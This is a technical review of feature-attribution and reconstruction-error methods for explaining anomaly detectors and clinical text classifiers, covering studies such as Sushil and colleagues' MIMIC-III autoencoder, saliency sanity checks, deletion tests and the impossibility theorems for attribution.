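Takeishi (2019), in *Shapley Values of Reconstruction Errors of PCA for Explaining Anomaly Detection*, measured how often raw errors mislead in this way. The data described cars by 11 features such as price, weight and engine size. After fitting PCA to 300 cars, Takeishi altered 87 others, replacing one value at a time with the highest value of that feature in the test set, for 957 trials in all. The altered feature had the largest error in 31.6% of trials and was among the top three in 60.5%. In one trial, Takeishi altered the car's weight,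 but engine size had the largest error.

Takeishi's alternative splits the total error among the features using Shapley values, which SHAP approximates. To score a set of features, the method keeps their recorded values, treats the others as unknown, and computes the expected error over the values that are likely given the known ones. This was a clear improvement, putting the altered feature first in 48.4% of trials and in the top three in 80.1%. In some trials, probably no method could have succeeded, because a car already near the maximum barely changes. On ten public anomaly datasets, the typical correlation between raw errors and their Shapley values ranged from 0.76 to 0.98, so the choice of method often makes little difference.

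*Explaining Anomalies Detected by Autoencoders Using SHAP* (Antwarg, Miller and colleagues, 2019) applies SHAP to the restored values instead. The method first picks the features that make up most of the total error. For each of these, KernelSHAP scores how the other inputs moved the restored value. Inputs that pushed it away from the recorded value contribute to the anomaly, and inputs that pushed it towards the recorded value offset the anomaly. In the paper's example, a healthy 30-year-old receives a large painkiller prescription five days after another prescription. His age, his health and the earlier prescription all led the autoencoder to restore a much smaller amount. A recent car accident pushed the restored amount up and may well be the innocent explanation.

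Antwarg and colleagues gave experts at a car manufacturer 114 suspicious warranty claims with explanations of this kind. In more than 85% of the claims, the first one to three features listed explained why the claim was unusual, and the four experts interviewed found the display helpful. The study did not compare these explanations with a plain list of errors. In a test on artificial data, one feature was the sum of two others, and the researchers altered the sum in some records. The method identified all three features in all but 7 of 5,000 anomalies, and in those 7 too after the researchers enlarged the background set, the sample of records that supplies stand-in values. But the correct answer was all three features, so the test doesn't show that the method can single out the altered one. Takeishi also objects that KernelSHAP treats features as independent, whereas detecting anomalies by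 reconstruction depends on the relationships between features.

*Unlocking Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Autoencoders* (Kobayashi, Khasanova and colleagues, 2023) traces the error back through the network. Each output starts with its own squared error, divided by the number of features. The method then divides each layer's total among the units in the previous layer, in proportion to how much each contributed. The input scores add up to the total error, and a feature can receive a share of the errors it caused in other outputs.

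Kobayashi and colleagues tested this on database logs with 21 features by corrupting one feature in each of 100 records. Raw errors usually identified the corrupted feature when its new value was zero or random, but did poorly when the researchers chose a value that kept the feature's own error small while increasing the others. SHAP and relevance propagation handled all three kinds of corruption, and relevance propagation was 1,000 to 10,000 times faster. Results on photographs of damaged objects were mixed. Average precision, a score from 0 to 1 for how well the highlighted pixels match the damage, was 0.328 overall for their method and 0.298 for raw error. Their method scored higher than raw error on misplaced transistors (0.888 against 0.494) but lower on holes in hazelnuts (0.240 against 0.455). The researchers think the score undervalues their method because many of the wrongly highlighted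 pixels are right beside the damage.

### Brain scans of children with a rare disease

*Personalized MRI-based characterization of subcortical anomalies in Ataxia-Telangiectasia using deep-learning* (Saini, Salazar-Vilches et al., 2025) uses per-feature reconstruction errors to study a rare inherited disease that damages the cerebellum and causes movement disorders. Its autoencoder reconstructs 13 measurements from brain scans: blood flow in six regions and water diffusion in seven. The network also takes age, sex, combinations of the two, and brain volumes as inputs, but doesn't reconstruct them. The researchers trained and validated it on 100 healthy children, then tested it on 10 other healthy children and 16 with the disease.

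The median error was 0.0045 for the children with the disease and 0.0004 for healthy children, though the ranges overlapped slightly. The largest discrepancy in diffusion was in the grey matter of the cerebellum, where the restored values were on average 553 × 10⁻⁶ mm²/s too low. Earlier studies had found raised diffusion in these patients' cerebellums, which supports the method. The errors in deeper regions were new findings. Restored blood flow was 5.8 mL per 100 g per minute too high in the caudate and 5.1 too low in the pallidum, two regions involved in controlling movement.

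A ranking by reconstruction error depends on units, as a ranking by slope does. Saini and colleagues divided diffusion values by 3,000 and blood flow values by 100 before training. A discrepancy of 553 in diffusion then becomes 0.18 and one of 5.8 in blood flow becomes 0.058, so the diffusion discrepancy adds about ten times as much to the squared error. Other divisors could change the order.

The patients were also older than the healthy children (median age 12.0 years against 5.5) and had smaller cerebellums (median volume 70 mL against 133 mL). Age and volume are both inputs to the network, so an unusual volume could distort the restored blood flow in an otherwise normal region. Restored blood flow in the hippocampus was 1.3 units too low in the patients, but it was also 1.7 units too low in the healthy test children. Saini and colleagues used SHAP to see which regions influenced the restoration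 of others, excluding each region's effect on itself. They caution that these scores don't establish causes and that some of the patterns are probably spurious because there were so few patients.

### Abnormal records that the autoencoder restores well

Anomaly detection also assumes that abnormal records have large errors. Bouman and Heskes (2025) prove in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Are Unreliable* that this assumption can fail completely. In the laboratory example, the autoencoder reconstructs the record (600, 300, 200) with zero error because its values have the usual ratio, even though each is a hundred times too high. The record with one raised value has a total error of 13.

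The same holds for PCA with any number of components. Let V be the matrix whose columns are the directions that the code keeps, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. PCA restores a centred record a as aVVᵀ. For any code c, the record a = cVᵀ satisfies

aVVᵀ = cVᵀVVᵀ = cVᵀ = a

because VᵀV is the identity matrix. The entries of c can be as large as one likes, so there are perfectly restored records at any distance from the training data. A fully trained linear autoencoder keeps the same directions and has the same problem.

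Nonlinear networks can behave similarly. Few ReLU units switch on or off beyond the edge of the training data, so a ReLU network becomes roughly linear there and may still reconstruct records far outside the normal range well. Sigmoid units level off, which limits this effect. But when the normal data form two clusters, a sigmoid network can also accurately reconstruct records between the clusters that belong to neither.

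Bouman and Heskes demonstrated the failure on images of handwritten digits, using an autoencoder trained on 4s, 5s and 7s with a code of only two numbers. By decoding points across the range of codes, they found an image that resembled none of the three digits but had an error of 0.014, while the lowest error for any normal digit was 8.47. Ranking by error can therefore place an abnormal image as more normal than every genuine example. They built this image deliberately, so the experiment doesn't show how often real anomalies escape detection.

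Ordinary training lowers the error on the training data but doesn't constrain it elsewhere. In the ideal case described by *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection* (2025), the error rises wherever the training data become sparser. Bouman and Heskes found failures that *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* (2026) attributes to networks that can reconstruct too broad a range of records. It also identifies the opposite failure, in which the network loses variation that is normal for only one group, so healthy members of that group can look abnormal.

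Reconstruction error can vary widely between groups of normal records. *ARES* (2022) found this with an autoencoder trained on all ten digits, and proposed comparing each record's error with the errors of similar training records. Records from a hospital ward with long, varied notes might have large errors because such notes are hard to reconstruct. A single threshold for the whole hospital would flag many of these records and could miss an odd record from a ward with short, standard notes.

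Bouman and Heskes recommend that anyone who uses a nonlinear autoencoder to detect anomalies should at least search for abnormal records with small errors. If the code has only two numbers, an auditor can decode a grid of points and inspect the results. For longer codes, they suggest a search that follows the gradient of the error. If the search finds no such records, that result applies only to the network searched. In their experiments, whether abnormal records had small errors depended on the random starting weights and on which digits counted as normal. The problem sometimes disappeared after one pass through the training data and came back after the next.

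## What did the two rankings show about a model of patient notes?

In 2018, Sushil and colleagues applied both rankings to a pipeline that made predictions from hospital notes. They believed they were the first to interpret patient representations in this way. Riccardo Miotto and colleagues had already trained the same type of network, a stacked denoising autoencoder, on patient records in *Deep Patient* (2016), but they used structured data plus 300 topics extracted from the text, while Sushil and colleagues used only the text.

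### The notes and the networks

The notes came from MIMIC-III, a freely accessible database of critical-care records. The researchers chose adults with a single hospital admission and left out all discharge reports because they directly indicate whether the patient died in hospital. The average patient still had about 30 notes containing 13,000 words. The researchers trained on 24,650 patients, tuned on 3,081 and tested on another 3,081. They replaced numbers with the placeholder "numeric_val" and dropped terms that occurred fewer than five times, which left 71,001 word features.

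Sushil and colleagues chose the autoencoder's settings by random search. The selected autoencoder had only one layer, which turned the 71,001 word scores into a representation of 800 numbers. During training, the software set 5% of the scores to zero. The researchers measured reconstruction error only at the first layer, but here that layer is the whole encoder. They chose the number of layers by comparing how well the resulting representations predicted patients' diagnoses, so labels influenced the autoencoder's design, though not its weights.

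The researchers then trained separate classifiers on the representation for six tasks. For comparison, they also trained classifiers directly on the word scores. These are called the word-count models below. For the three mortality tasks, they measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. For the other tasks they used a weighted F-score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed cases and false alarms.

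| Task | Measure | Word-count model | Autoencoder pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital (13.1% of patients) | AUC | 0.9457 | 0.9194 |
| Death within 30 days of discharge (3.9%) | AUC | 0.5949 | 0.7965 |
| Death within a year of discharge (12.2%) | AUC | 0.7942 | 0.7980 |
| Main diagnosis, 20 categories | F-score | 0.7016 | 0.6500 |
| Main procedure, 18 categories | F-score | 0.7366 | 0.6746 |
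| Gender | F-score | 0.9847 | 0.8775 |

The autoencoder pipeline was significantly better than the word-count model only at predicting death within 30 days. The two did not differ significantly at one year, and the word-count model did better on the other four tasks. Sushil and colleagues think the pipeline did better at 30 days because there were so few deaths to learn from. The autoencoder had already learned from every patient which words occur together, so its classifier had less left to learn.

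That is plausible, but the classifiers also differed in design. The random search gave the word-count model ten layers for the 30-day task and one for the one-year task. A ten-layer network with roughly 950 deaths in its training data may have trained badly, in which case the gap of 0.20 exaggerates the benefit of the autoencoder.

### Misspellings at the top, "woman" near the bottom

Sushil and colleagues found that the ten words the autoencoder restored with the smallest error were "stumnz", "jajhnx", "a-fibril", "lsc.o", "potentiallly", "yesh", "forcal", "contbributing", "hyponatremia-on" and "pre-exiusting". The ten with the largest error were "picc" (a long catheter for giving drugs), "woman", "osh" (outside hospital), "fall", "man", "stent", "he", "wife", "repair" and "bleed".

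Error rose steeply with word frequency. The Spearman correlation between the two, which compares two rankings on a scale from −1 to 1, was 0.87. The researchers also trained an autoencoder on 83,310 medical concepts that software had extracted from the notes, and found a correlation of 0.88. Concept codes have no spelling, so the pattern probably has more to do with rarity than with typing errors.

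Sushil and colleagues suggest two explanations. Frequent words may have high entropy, meaning their values are harder to predict, or the network may have memorised the rare ones. Low variance alone could produce the same ranking, as explained above. The entropy explanation is similar because, for a word that is either present or absent, entropy and variance both rise as the share of patients whose notes contain it approaches half.

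The study used TF-IDF scores, which give rare words extra weight, but this only narrows the gap in variance between rare and common words. Under one common formula, the score for a word that occurs once is the natural logarithm of the total number of patients divided by the number who have the word. A word found in the notes of one training patient in 24,650 then scores 10.1 and has a variance of about 0.004. A word that 40% of patients have scores 0.92, and its variance is about 0.20, roughly 50 times larger. Under this formula, the variance is highest for words that about one patient in ten has, and zero for words that everybody has. That may be why the bottom ten includes "stent" and "picc" but not "the" or "of".

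The study reports only the average error over all training patients, so "jajhnx" could be one of the best-encoded words or one of the worst. The average over only the patients whose notes contain "jajhnx" would show whether the network had memorised the word or ignored it.

### The words that moved the predictions

The sensitivity method can pool slopes over many patients, but each list that Sushil and colleagues published for the pipeline covers a single test patient. The table shows the first six of the twelve words in each list. The 30-day and one-year lists are for one patient, and the last three are for another.

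| Task | Patient's true class | Highest-ranked words |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | died | vasopressin, pressors, focused, dnr, dopamine, acidosis |
| Death within 30 days | died | leaflet, structurally, pacemaker, sda, periventricular, excursion |
| Death within a year | died | magnevist, signal, decisions, periventricular, embolus, underestimated |
| Main diagnosis | digestive disease | numeric_val, previous, rhythm, no, flexure, dementia |
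| Main procedure | digestive operation | numeric_val, no, of, enzymes, extubated, rhythm |
| Gender | male | woman, female, she, man, he, male |

The first list makes clinical sense. Vasopressin and dopamine are pressors, drugs that raise dangerously low blood pressure, and "dnr" stands for "do not resuscitate". Continuous dialysis appears further down. None of the twelve words is a misspelling, although the autoencoder restored misspellings best.

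The other mortality lists are harder to interpret. "Leaflet" and "excursion" could come from a report on a heart valve, and Magnevist is a contrast agent for MRI scans. Most of the top words in these two lists do not occur in the patient's notes. The table gives the patient's true outcome, not the model's prediction, so the 30-day list may explain a mistaken prediction of survival. On the validation patients, the pipeline's 30-day predictions agreed with those of a second text model no more often than expected by chance. The agreement score was exactly zero, as it would be if one of the models gave every patient the same answer.

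The diagnosis list includes "rhythm", "previous", "of", "sinus" and "tracing". Sushil and colleagues traced these to a stock phrase in heart-recording reports, "Sinus rhythm. Compared to the previous tracing of". They take this as a sign that the pipeline learned which words occur together, even though its input contained no word order. This makes the list hard to interpret, because nobody could guess the phrase from "of". *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers* describes the same problem in other models, where scores for single words miss expressions such as "chronic kidney disease" and often highlight isolated or function words instead.

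Sushil and colleagues conclude that the classifiers use the absence of words as a clue. They say that "woman", "female" and "she" rank highest for the male patient because they are missing, and that the missing "numeric_val" may indicate that staff did not do certain laboratory tests. The slopes don't quite support this, because a steep slope for "woman" means only that adding a little of the word would change the prediction. Measuring the effect of its absence would require a baseline that contains the word, or a second run with "woman" inserted into the notes.

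The researchers also found little overlap between the lists for different tasks, and infer that each classifier picks out what its own task needs. The best evidence comes from one patient's 30-day and one-year lists, which share only "periventricular". But everyone who dies within 30 days also dies within a year, so the two tasks should depend on many of the same words, and the small overlap could equally mean that the rankings are unstable. The diagnosis and procedure lists, which also come from one patient, share five of their twelve words: "numeric_val", "no", "rhythm", "of" and "to".

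### Badly restored words that the classifier used

Four of the ten worst-restored words, "woman", "man", "he" and "wife", are among the nine highest-ranked words for gender. The representation still retains information about the patient's gender, since the pipeline's F-score is 0.88 and always guessing "male" would score about 0.41. An auditor who had only the reconstruction ranking might wrongly conclude that this information had been lost.

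The likely explanation is redundancy. A man's notes may contain "he" 200 times, as well as "his", "him" and "man". The decoder has to restore each word's score separately, and it makes a large error if it returns 120 mentions of "he" instead of 200. The classifier only has to detect that male words outnumber female ones.

Compression did lose some information about gender, however. The word-count model reached 0.98 on the same task, noticeably better than the model that used the compressed notes. Sushil and colleagues say the classifiers still select frequent terms that the autoencoder encodes badly, but their measurements don't establish that the encoding is bad. Raw error shows that the decoder restored "he" inaccurately, but it doesn't measure how much of the variation in "he" the 800 numbers preserved.

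### "Autopsy" and "morgue"

Comparing the two models that predict death in hospital gives the most useful result for an auditor. For one patient whose death both models predicted, the word-count model's top four words were "expired", "autopsy", "morgue" and "cmo" (comfort measures only). The autoencoder pipeline ranked "vasopressin", "pressors", "focused" and "dnr" highest for the same patient.

Notes that mention the morgue already reveal that the patient died, so a model is not needed to predict the death. Removing the discharge reports was not enough to prevent this leak. The remaining notes fall into 14 categories, according to *Unsupervised patient representations with interpretable classification decisions*, a talk by Sushil, Šuster and colleagues on the same work. The models received all of these notes up to the end of the stay. The model with the more obvious leak had an AUC of 0.9457,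 and an auditor who relied on that figure would have preferred it.

Sushil and colleagues had also found the leak without a network. They used a chi-squared test, which checks whether a word occurs more often with one outcome than chance would explain, and it picked out "autopsy", "expired" and "funeral". The test shows that these words predict death in the data, and the sensitivity ranking shows that the trained model responds to them. Neither result shows that this patient's notes mention an autopsy, because a word can have a steep slope even when it is absent from the notes.

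In the second comparison, the patient died, and only the word-count model predicted the death. The pipeline's list includes "cad" (coronary artery disease), "cabg" (coronary bypass surgery), "preop", "bypass" and "sternotomy". These words seem to describe a heart operation, and the pipeline may have given this patient the low risk that is usual after planned surgery. The word-count model's list again began with "expired" and "autopsy". Its lists for the two patients share eight of ten words, while the pipeline's share none.

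Some of the eight shared words don't indicate death, such as "pre-bypass", "prebypass" and "diseasecoronary" (two words run together). These may well lower the predicted risk, but the lists don't show whether each slope is positive or negative. An auditor would want to know that before deciding whether "diseasecoronary" is a shortcut based on one department's formatting.

The rankings do not show that the autoencoder removed the leak. "Autopsy" could be thirteenth on the pipeline's list, or high on another patient's. Even "dnr" records a decision by the patient, the family or the doctors, and may date from the last hours of life. The direct test is to delete "expired", "autopsy", "morgue" and similar words from the test notes and measure both AUCs again. Sushil and colleagues did not do this, but their experiment with medical concepts gives a rough idea of the result. The concepts cover only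 problems, treatments and tests, which excludes words such as "expired" and "post-mortem". When a classifier used the concepts directly, the AUC for death in hospital fell from 0.9457 to 0.9088, so most of the accuracy apparently does not depend on those words. The comparison is confounded because switching to concepts also removed many harmless words and introduced errors from the extraction software.

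The study did not test whether the rankings reflected what the networks compute. It had no deletion test, in which researchers remove the top-ranked words and check whether the prediction changes more than it does after removing random words. The researchers also did not replace the trained weights with random numbers to see whether the lists changed. The main evidence for the sensitivity ranking is that many of its words look sensible, which does not show that the ranking matches what the model computes.

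### From ranked words to rules

Three of the four researchers soon turned from ranked lists to if-then rules in *Rule induction for global explanation of trained models* (Sushil, Šuster and Daelemans, 2018). They object that a list does not show how words combine or which class each word supports. For each document, their method computes gradient times input for the predicted class and keeps only the sign. A value of 1 means that the word occurs and supports the predicted class, −1 means that it occurs and counts against that class, and 0 almost always means that it is absent. The method keeps 1,000 words, and a standard rule-learning program then looks for rules that reproduce the network's outputs.

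The researchers tested this on newsgroup posts about medicine, space, electronics and cryptography, not on clinical notes. One rule assigned a post to electronics if "circuit" had the value 1, and it matched the network's output for all 32 posts it covered. Another combined nine conditions, including the absence of "medication" and "key", apparently to exclude medicine and cryptography. The researchers measured the rules' fidelity, which is how well they reproduce the network's outputs, correct or not, and found an average F-score of 0.80. When a rule assigned a post to a class, the network had usually assigned it to the same class (precision 0.95), but the rules missed about three in ten of the posts the network put in each class (recall 0.69).

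The score of 0.80 is probably inflated. The researchers fitted the rules to the network's outputs on the test posts and scored them on the same posts, so the result does not show how well the rules would work on new posts. The signs also come from the slope for the class the network predicted, so the rule learner's input already contains some information about the class it has to predict.

The rules also varied with the settings of the rule-learning program. The researchers compared the best rule set for each topic with others that scored within 1% of it. On average, 48% to 90% of the rules matched exactly, depending on the topic and on how the researchers selected the 1,000 words. Yet the competing sets classified 93% to 98% of the posts identically. An auditor who received only one of these rule sets could easily assume that no other set described the network as well.

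*Distilling neural networks into skipgram-level decision lists* (2020) applied the approach to clinical text again. It explains recurrent networks, which process words in order, with rules about skipgrams. A skipgram is a short word sequence that may leave out words in between, so it can keep "no" together with "infection", which a list of single words would separate. The final version appeared as *Contextual explanation rules for neural clinical classifiers* (Sushil, Suster and Daelemans, 2021).

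Sushil and colleagues built an artificial dataset for identifying sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They also tested the method on other clinical data and on sentiment analysis, which sorts texts by the attitude they express. Fidelity was high throughout, though this does not show that the network itself performs well. In an early version of the experiment, the average F-score was above 0.9. One rule from that version labeled a record "septic" when "infection" and "tachypnea" (rapid breathing) both had positive importance. It held for 1,263 of the 1,285 records it covered.

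The researchers knew which terms mattered in the artificial data, so they could check whether the top-ranked terms were the right ones, which was impossible with the 2018 lists. In the early version, the most accurate network's important terms covered only 26% of the terms that mattered, and its gradients were small and spread over many words. The network may have relied on other words that tend to appear with the true ones, or the gradients may have missed terms it used.

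## How can an auditor tell whether a ranking reflects the model?

The word list headed by "vasopressin" and "pressors" is plausible, meaning it agrees with what a clinician would expect. An auditor needs it to be faithful, meaning it matches what the model computes. A mortality model might depend on an abbreviation that only one intensive-care unit uses, but doctors would find a ranking full of drugs for low blood pressure more convincing than one that included the abbreviation.

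For a real model, an auditor has no known correct ranking to compare against. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) points out that anyone who knew which features mattered to a model would not need to estimate their importance. Researchers therefore test rankings indirectly. They scramble the model and check whether the ranking changes, delete the top-ranked features and check whether the output changes, or build a dataset in which they already know which features matter.

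### Scrambling the weights or the labels

If a ranking explains what a network has learned, it should change when the network loses that learning. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this on image classifiers in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back, and compared each new saliency map with the original. They also trained a new network on the same images with shuffled labels. It memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels but did no better than chance on new images.

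The plain gradient passed both tests, and so did GradCAM, which uses gradients at a late layer to mark regions of an image. Guided backpropagation failed. It produces cleaner pictures by setting negative gradients to zero as they pass back through each ReLU unit, but its maps hardly changed even after the researchers randomised every layer. The maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, an image filter that involves no trained model.

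With integrated gradients and gradient times input, the outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar. But when they ranked pixels by signed score, the correlation with the original ranking fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. Both methods multiply a gradient by the input, so the input's shape remains visible in the map whatever the gradient is.

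Word counts have the same problem. Suppose a patient's notes contain 2,000 of the 71,001 words in the vocabulary. Gradient times input gives the other 69,001 words a score of zero under any set of weights, so two unrelated networks would produce similar rankings of the whole vocabulary. An auditor should compare signed scores only for the words that appear in the notes.

Similarly, an auditor needs to compare a ranking by reconstruction error with a ranking by variance alone. If the two are nearly the same, the reconstruction-error ranking reveals little about what the autoencoder learned. The ranking Sushil and colleagues published might fail this check because it followed word frequency so closely.

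Passing a randomisation test shows only that the ranking depends on the weights or the labels. If an auditor reversed a gradient ranking, putting the least influential word first, the reversed ranking would pass too.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that failing the test may also prove less than it seems, because the choice of task confounds the comparison between trained and random networks. Adebayo and colleagues used standard image collections such as MNIST, in which each image contains only one handwritten digit. A trained network and a random one might both respond mainly to the digit, and a correct method would then produce similar maps for both.

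Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which the correct maps had to differ. For one task, they erased the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to tell damaged digits from intact ones. For another, they added a rectangle or a circle to some images, then trained one network to identify the digit and another the shape. They also paired photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from a chosen group of classes. Guided backpropagation now gave different maps for trained and random networks. In the tasks with several objects, both it and the plain gradient highlighted the object that determined the label.

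They judged these maps by eye, which Adebayo and colleagues had warned against, so the reply shows that guided backpropagation can respond to training but not how reliably. Both papers agree that a method whose output doesn't depend on the model is useless for explaining it. An unchanged ranking is strong evidence against a method only if the scrambled model should have produced a different one.

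### Deleting the top-ranked words

A deletion test checks the order of the list. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers, define two scores. If p is the probability that the model gives to its predicted class, then

comprehensiveness = p(full text) − p(text without the top-ranked words)

sufficiency = p(full text) − p(top-ranked words alone)

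Suppose a model predicts that a patient has a 90% risk of death. Deleting the ten top-ranked words lowers the predicted risk to 50%, so comprehensiveness is 0.40. Keeping only those ten words lowers it from 90% to 85%, so sufficiency is 0.05. A good ranking has high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency. To score a whole ranking, DeYoung and colleagues average each measure over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words.

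The table gives their results for a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. Attention refers to the weights the network assigns to words while processing a text. LIME runs the model on many altered copies of a text and fits a simple model to the outputs. Agreement with people is higher when the words that human annotators marked as evidence rank near the top.

| Ranking | Agreement with people | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
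|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

LIME agreed with people only slightly better than a random ranking did, but it had the best score on both deletion tests. Someone who chose a method by how sensible its words looked would have chosen attention instead. The gradient clearly beat the random ranking here, but on a task of checking claims against source texts, its sufficiency was 0.136, slightly worse than the random ranking's 0.122.

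The two deletion scores also rank the gradient and attention in opposite orders, though the differences are small. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) is about such conflicts. Researchers measure faithfulness in several ways, and an explanation can score better than another on one measure but worse on a different one.

### Texts and images unlike the training data

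When deleting features lowers the predicted probability, those features may have mattered, or the damaged input may be unlike anything in the training data. Hooker and colleagues showed how large the second effect can be by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with the average colour. A trained network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but new networks trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. The damaged photographs still contained most of the information needed to classify them, so the original network failed mainly because the input was unlike its training data.

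Deleting a few words from a clinical note is less drastic. Most words already have a count of zero for most patients, and Sushil and colleagues trained their autoencoder on notes with 5% of the scores set to zero. Deleting half of a patient's words would be a much larger change than the autoencoder saw in training. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) includes this concern in its definition of faithfulness. The scores must predict the effects of a stated set of changes to within a stated tolerance, and the developers must have trained the model on inputs changed in that way. Few models that auditors receive will have been trained this way.

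The results also depend on what replaces the deleted features. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) compared replacing pixels with the dataset's average and with random colours. They found that such choices can change the scores considerably, and that the method a metric scored best could vary from image to image. A method's good average score is therefore weak evidence about the single explanation an auditor has to judge.

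A developer can manipulate the scores. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes a procedure that detects texts with words removed and treats them differently from complete texts. On a task about clinical trials, it raised comprehensiveness from 0.15 to 0.61 for the gradient ranking and from 0.05 to 0.65 for a random ranking, without changing the model's F-score.

### Retraining after deletion

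Hooker and colleagues proposed a test called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", to tell whether accuracy drops because information was removed or because the altered images are unlike those the model was trained on. They replaced the top-ranked pixels in each training and test image with the average colour, then trained five new networks on the altered images and measured their accuracy. If the top-ranked pixels are informative, accuracy should fall further than it does when random pixels are replaced.

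On three image collections, rankings by plain gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than random rankings, and often did worse. Averaging the gradients over noisy copies of an input (SmoothGrad) did not help, but squaring them before averaging, or using their variance, helped a lot. Sushil and colleagues also squared gradients before averaging, but they averaged over patients instead of noisy copies of one input, so this result doesn't carry over to their method. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found that ROAR is biased towards blurry maps, which may explain part of the difference between methods.

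Retraining also changes what a deletion test measures. Without retraining, the test measures what the existing model responds to, while ROAR measures how much useful information remains for a new model. Suppose a mortality model depends on the word "morgue". After the auditor deletes that word and retrains, the new model can use "autopsy" instead, and accuracy hardly falls. ROAR would give a poor score to a ranking that correctly described the original model. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge both the change of model and the problem of redundant features. They suggest deleting features in stages, so that accuracy drops sharply when the last of a redundant group is removed.

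Hooker and colleagues' own demonstration on artificial data illustrates the difference. Only 4 of its 16 features contained any information about the label, and the researchers deliberately ranked those four last. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they deleted the other 12, so the worst possible ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy held until they began deleting the informative four, which they count as a success for ROAR. But all 16 features shared a large random disturbance, and a model can use the 12 uninformative features to estimate that disturbance and subtract it. The original model almost certainly did this. The test without retraining detected that the 12 features mattered to that model, even though they were useless for predicting the label on their own.

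To learn what a delivered model does, an auditor should therefore start with small, realistic deletions in that model. ROAR is more useful for comparing ranking methods in general, but it requires the training data and the means to train many new models.

### Planting the answer in the data

An auditor can also test a ranking on data built so that only certain features can matter. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, made images from a top and a bottom block. One block, chosen at random, contained a handwritten 0 or 1 that determined the correct label, and the other contained a square pattern that was the same for both labels. Trained networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking out the square pattern changed almost none of their predictions, so the networks relied on the digit.

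The gradients still highlighted both blocks. Shah and colleagues suspected that the digit's position in other images was responsible, and called this "feature leakage". To test this, they made a version with the digit always at the top. The gradients then highlighted only the digit.

They also proved a version of this result for an idealised network with one infinitely wide hidden layer. Each artificial input consists of several blocks, and the signal appears in one block from the first half. One of the classifiers that separate the two labels by the widest possible margin has a gradient that is equally large for every block in the first half and zero for every block in the second. With ten blocks, this gradient correctly rules out the five that never contain the signal, but it can't show which of the other five contains it in a particular input.

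Whether this counts as a failure depends on what the auditor wants to know. A network that detects digits in both positions may well respond to a few new strokes in either, and the gradient correctly reflects that. But the gradient is a poor guide to which part of this image produced this prediction. The same effect may explain why "woman", "female" and "she" topped the gender list for a male patient. Those words identify other patients, and the model responds to them wherever they might appear.

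How a network was trained made a large difference. Shah and colleagues also trained networks on images altered slightly to cause mistakes, a technique called adversarial training, and the gradients of these networks highlighted only the digit. The pattern was similar on ordinary images. The researchers made two copies of each image collection, one keeping only the pixels with the largest gradients and the other only those with the smallest, and trained new networks on each copy. When the gradients came from standard networks, the pixels with the smallest gradients gave higher accuracy on two collections of photographs if less than 40% of the pixels were kept. When they came from adversarially trained networks, the pixels with the largest gradients did better. A simpler standard network also passed this test on images of house numbers, so not all standard networks fail it.

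Only the planted test has a known answer, but that answer applies to the artificial task. An auditor who can retrain the model can bring the test closer to the real case. For text classifiers, Sarpong and Commey describe planting a known shortcut word, confirming that the trained model uses it, and checking whether the ranking puts it near the top. To test the hospital's model this way, the auditor could add a meaningless code to the notes of some patients who died and retrain it. If the model learned the code but the ranking did not put it near the top, the auditor would have good reason to distrust that ranking method on similar shortcuts.

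### Two models with the same score

Some rankings can't answer certain questions however carefully the auditor computes them. Take a model with one feature x, a baseline of 0 and an actual input of 1. Compare two possible models:

f(x) = x

g(x) = 2x up to x = 0.75, and 3 − 2x after that

The function g rises to 1.5 at x = 0.75, then falls and passes through 1 at x = 1. The distance from baseline to input is 1, so the integrated-gradients score is the average slope. For f the slope is always 1, so the score is 1. For g the slope is 2 for the first three quarters of the way and −2 for the last quarter, so the score is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1. SHAP also gives 1 for both, because with a single feature its score is the function's value at the input minus its value at the baseline.

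Yet raising x from 1 to 1.1 increases f to 1.1 and lowers g to 0.8. Somebody who read the score of 1 as "more of this feature means a higher output" would be right about f but wrong about g. The plain gradient at x = 1 distinguishes them, since it is 1 for f and −2 for g, but it is reliable only near that point. Lowering x from 1 raises g at first, as the slope of −2 suggests, but at x = 0.4 g has fallen to 0.8.

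Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this problem is general. Their theorem covers every method that is both linear and complete, in the sense explained for integrated gradients. Integrated gradients and SHAP are two such methods. A method is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, it gives each feature the score that its own function would get alone.

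The theorem also assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its actual value, and that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood that interests the auditor. The family of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest inside that neighbourhood with straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks with ReLU units easily satisfy this last condition.

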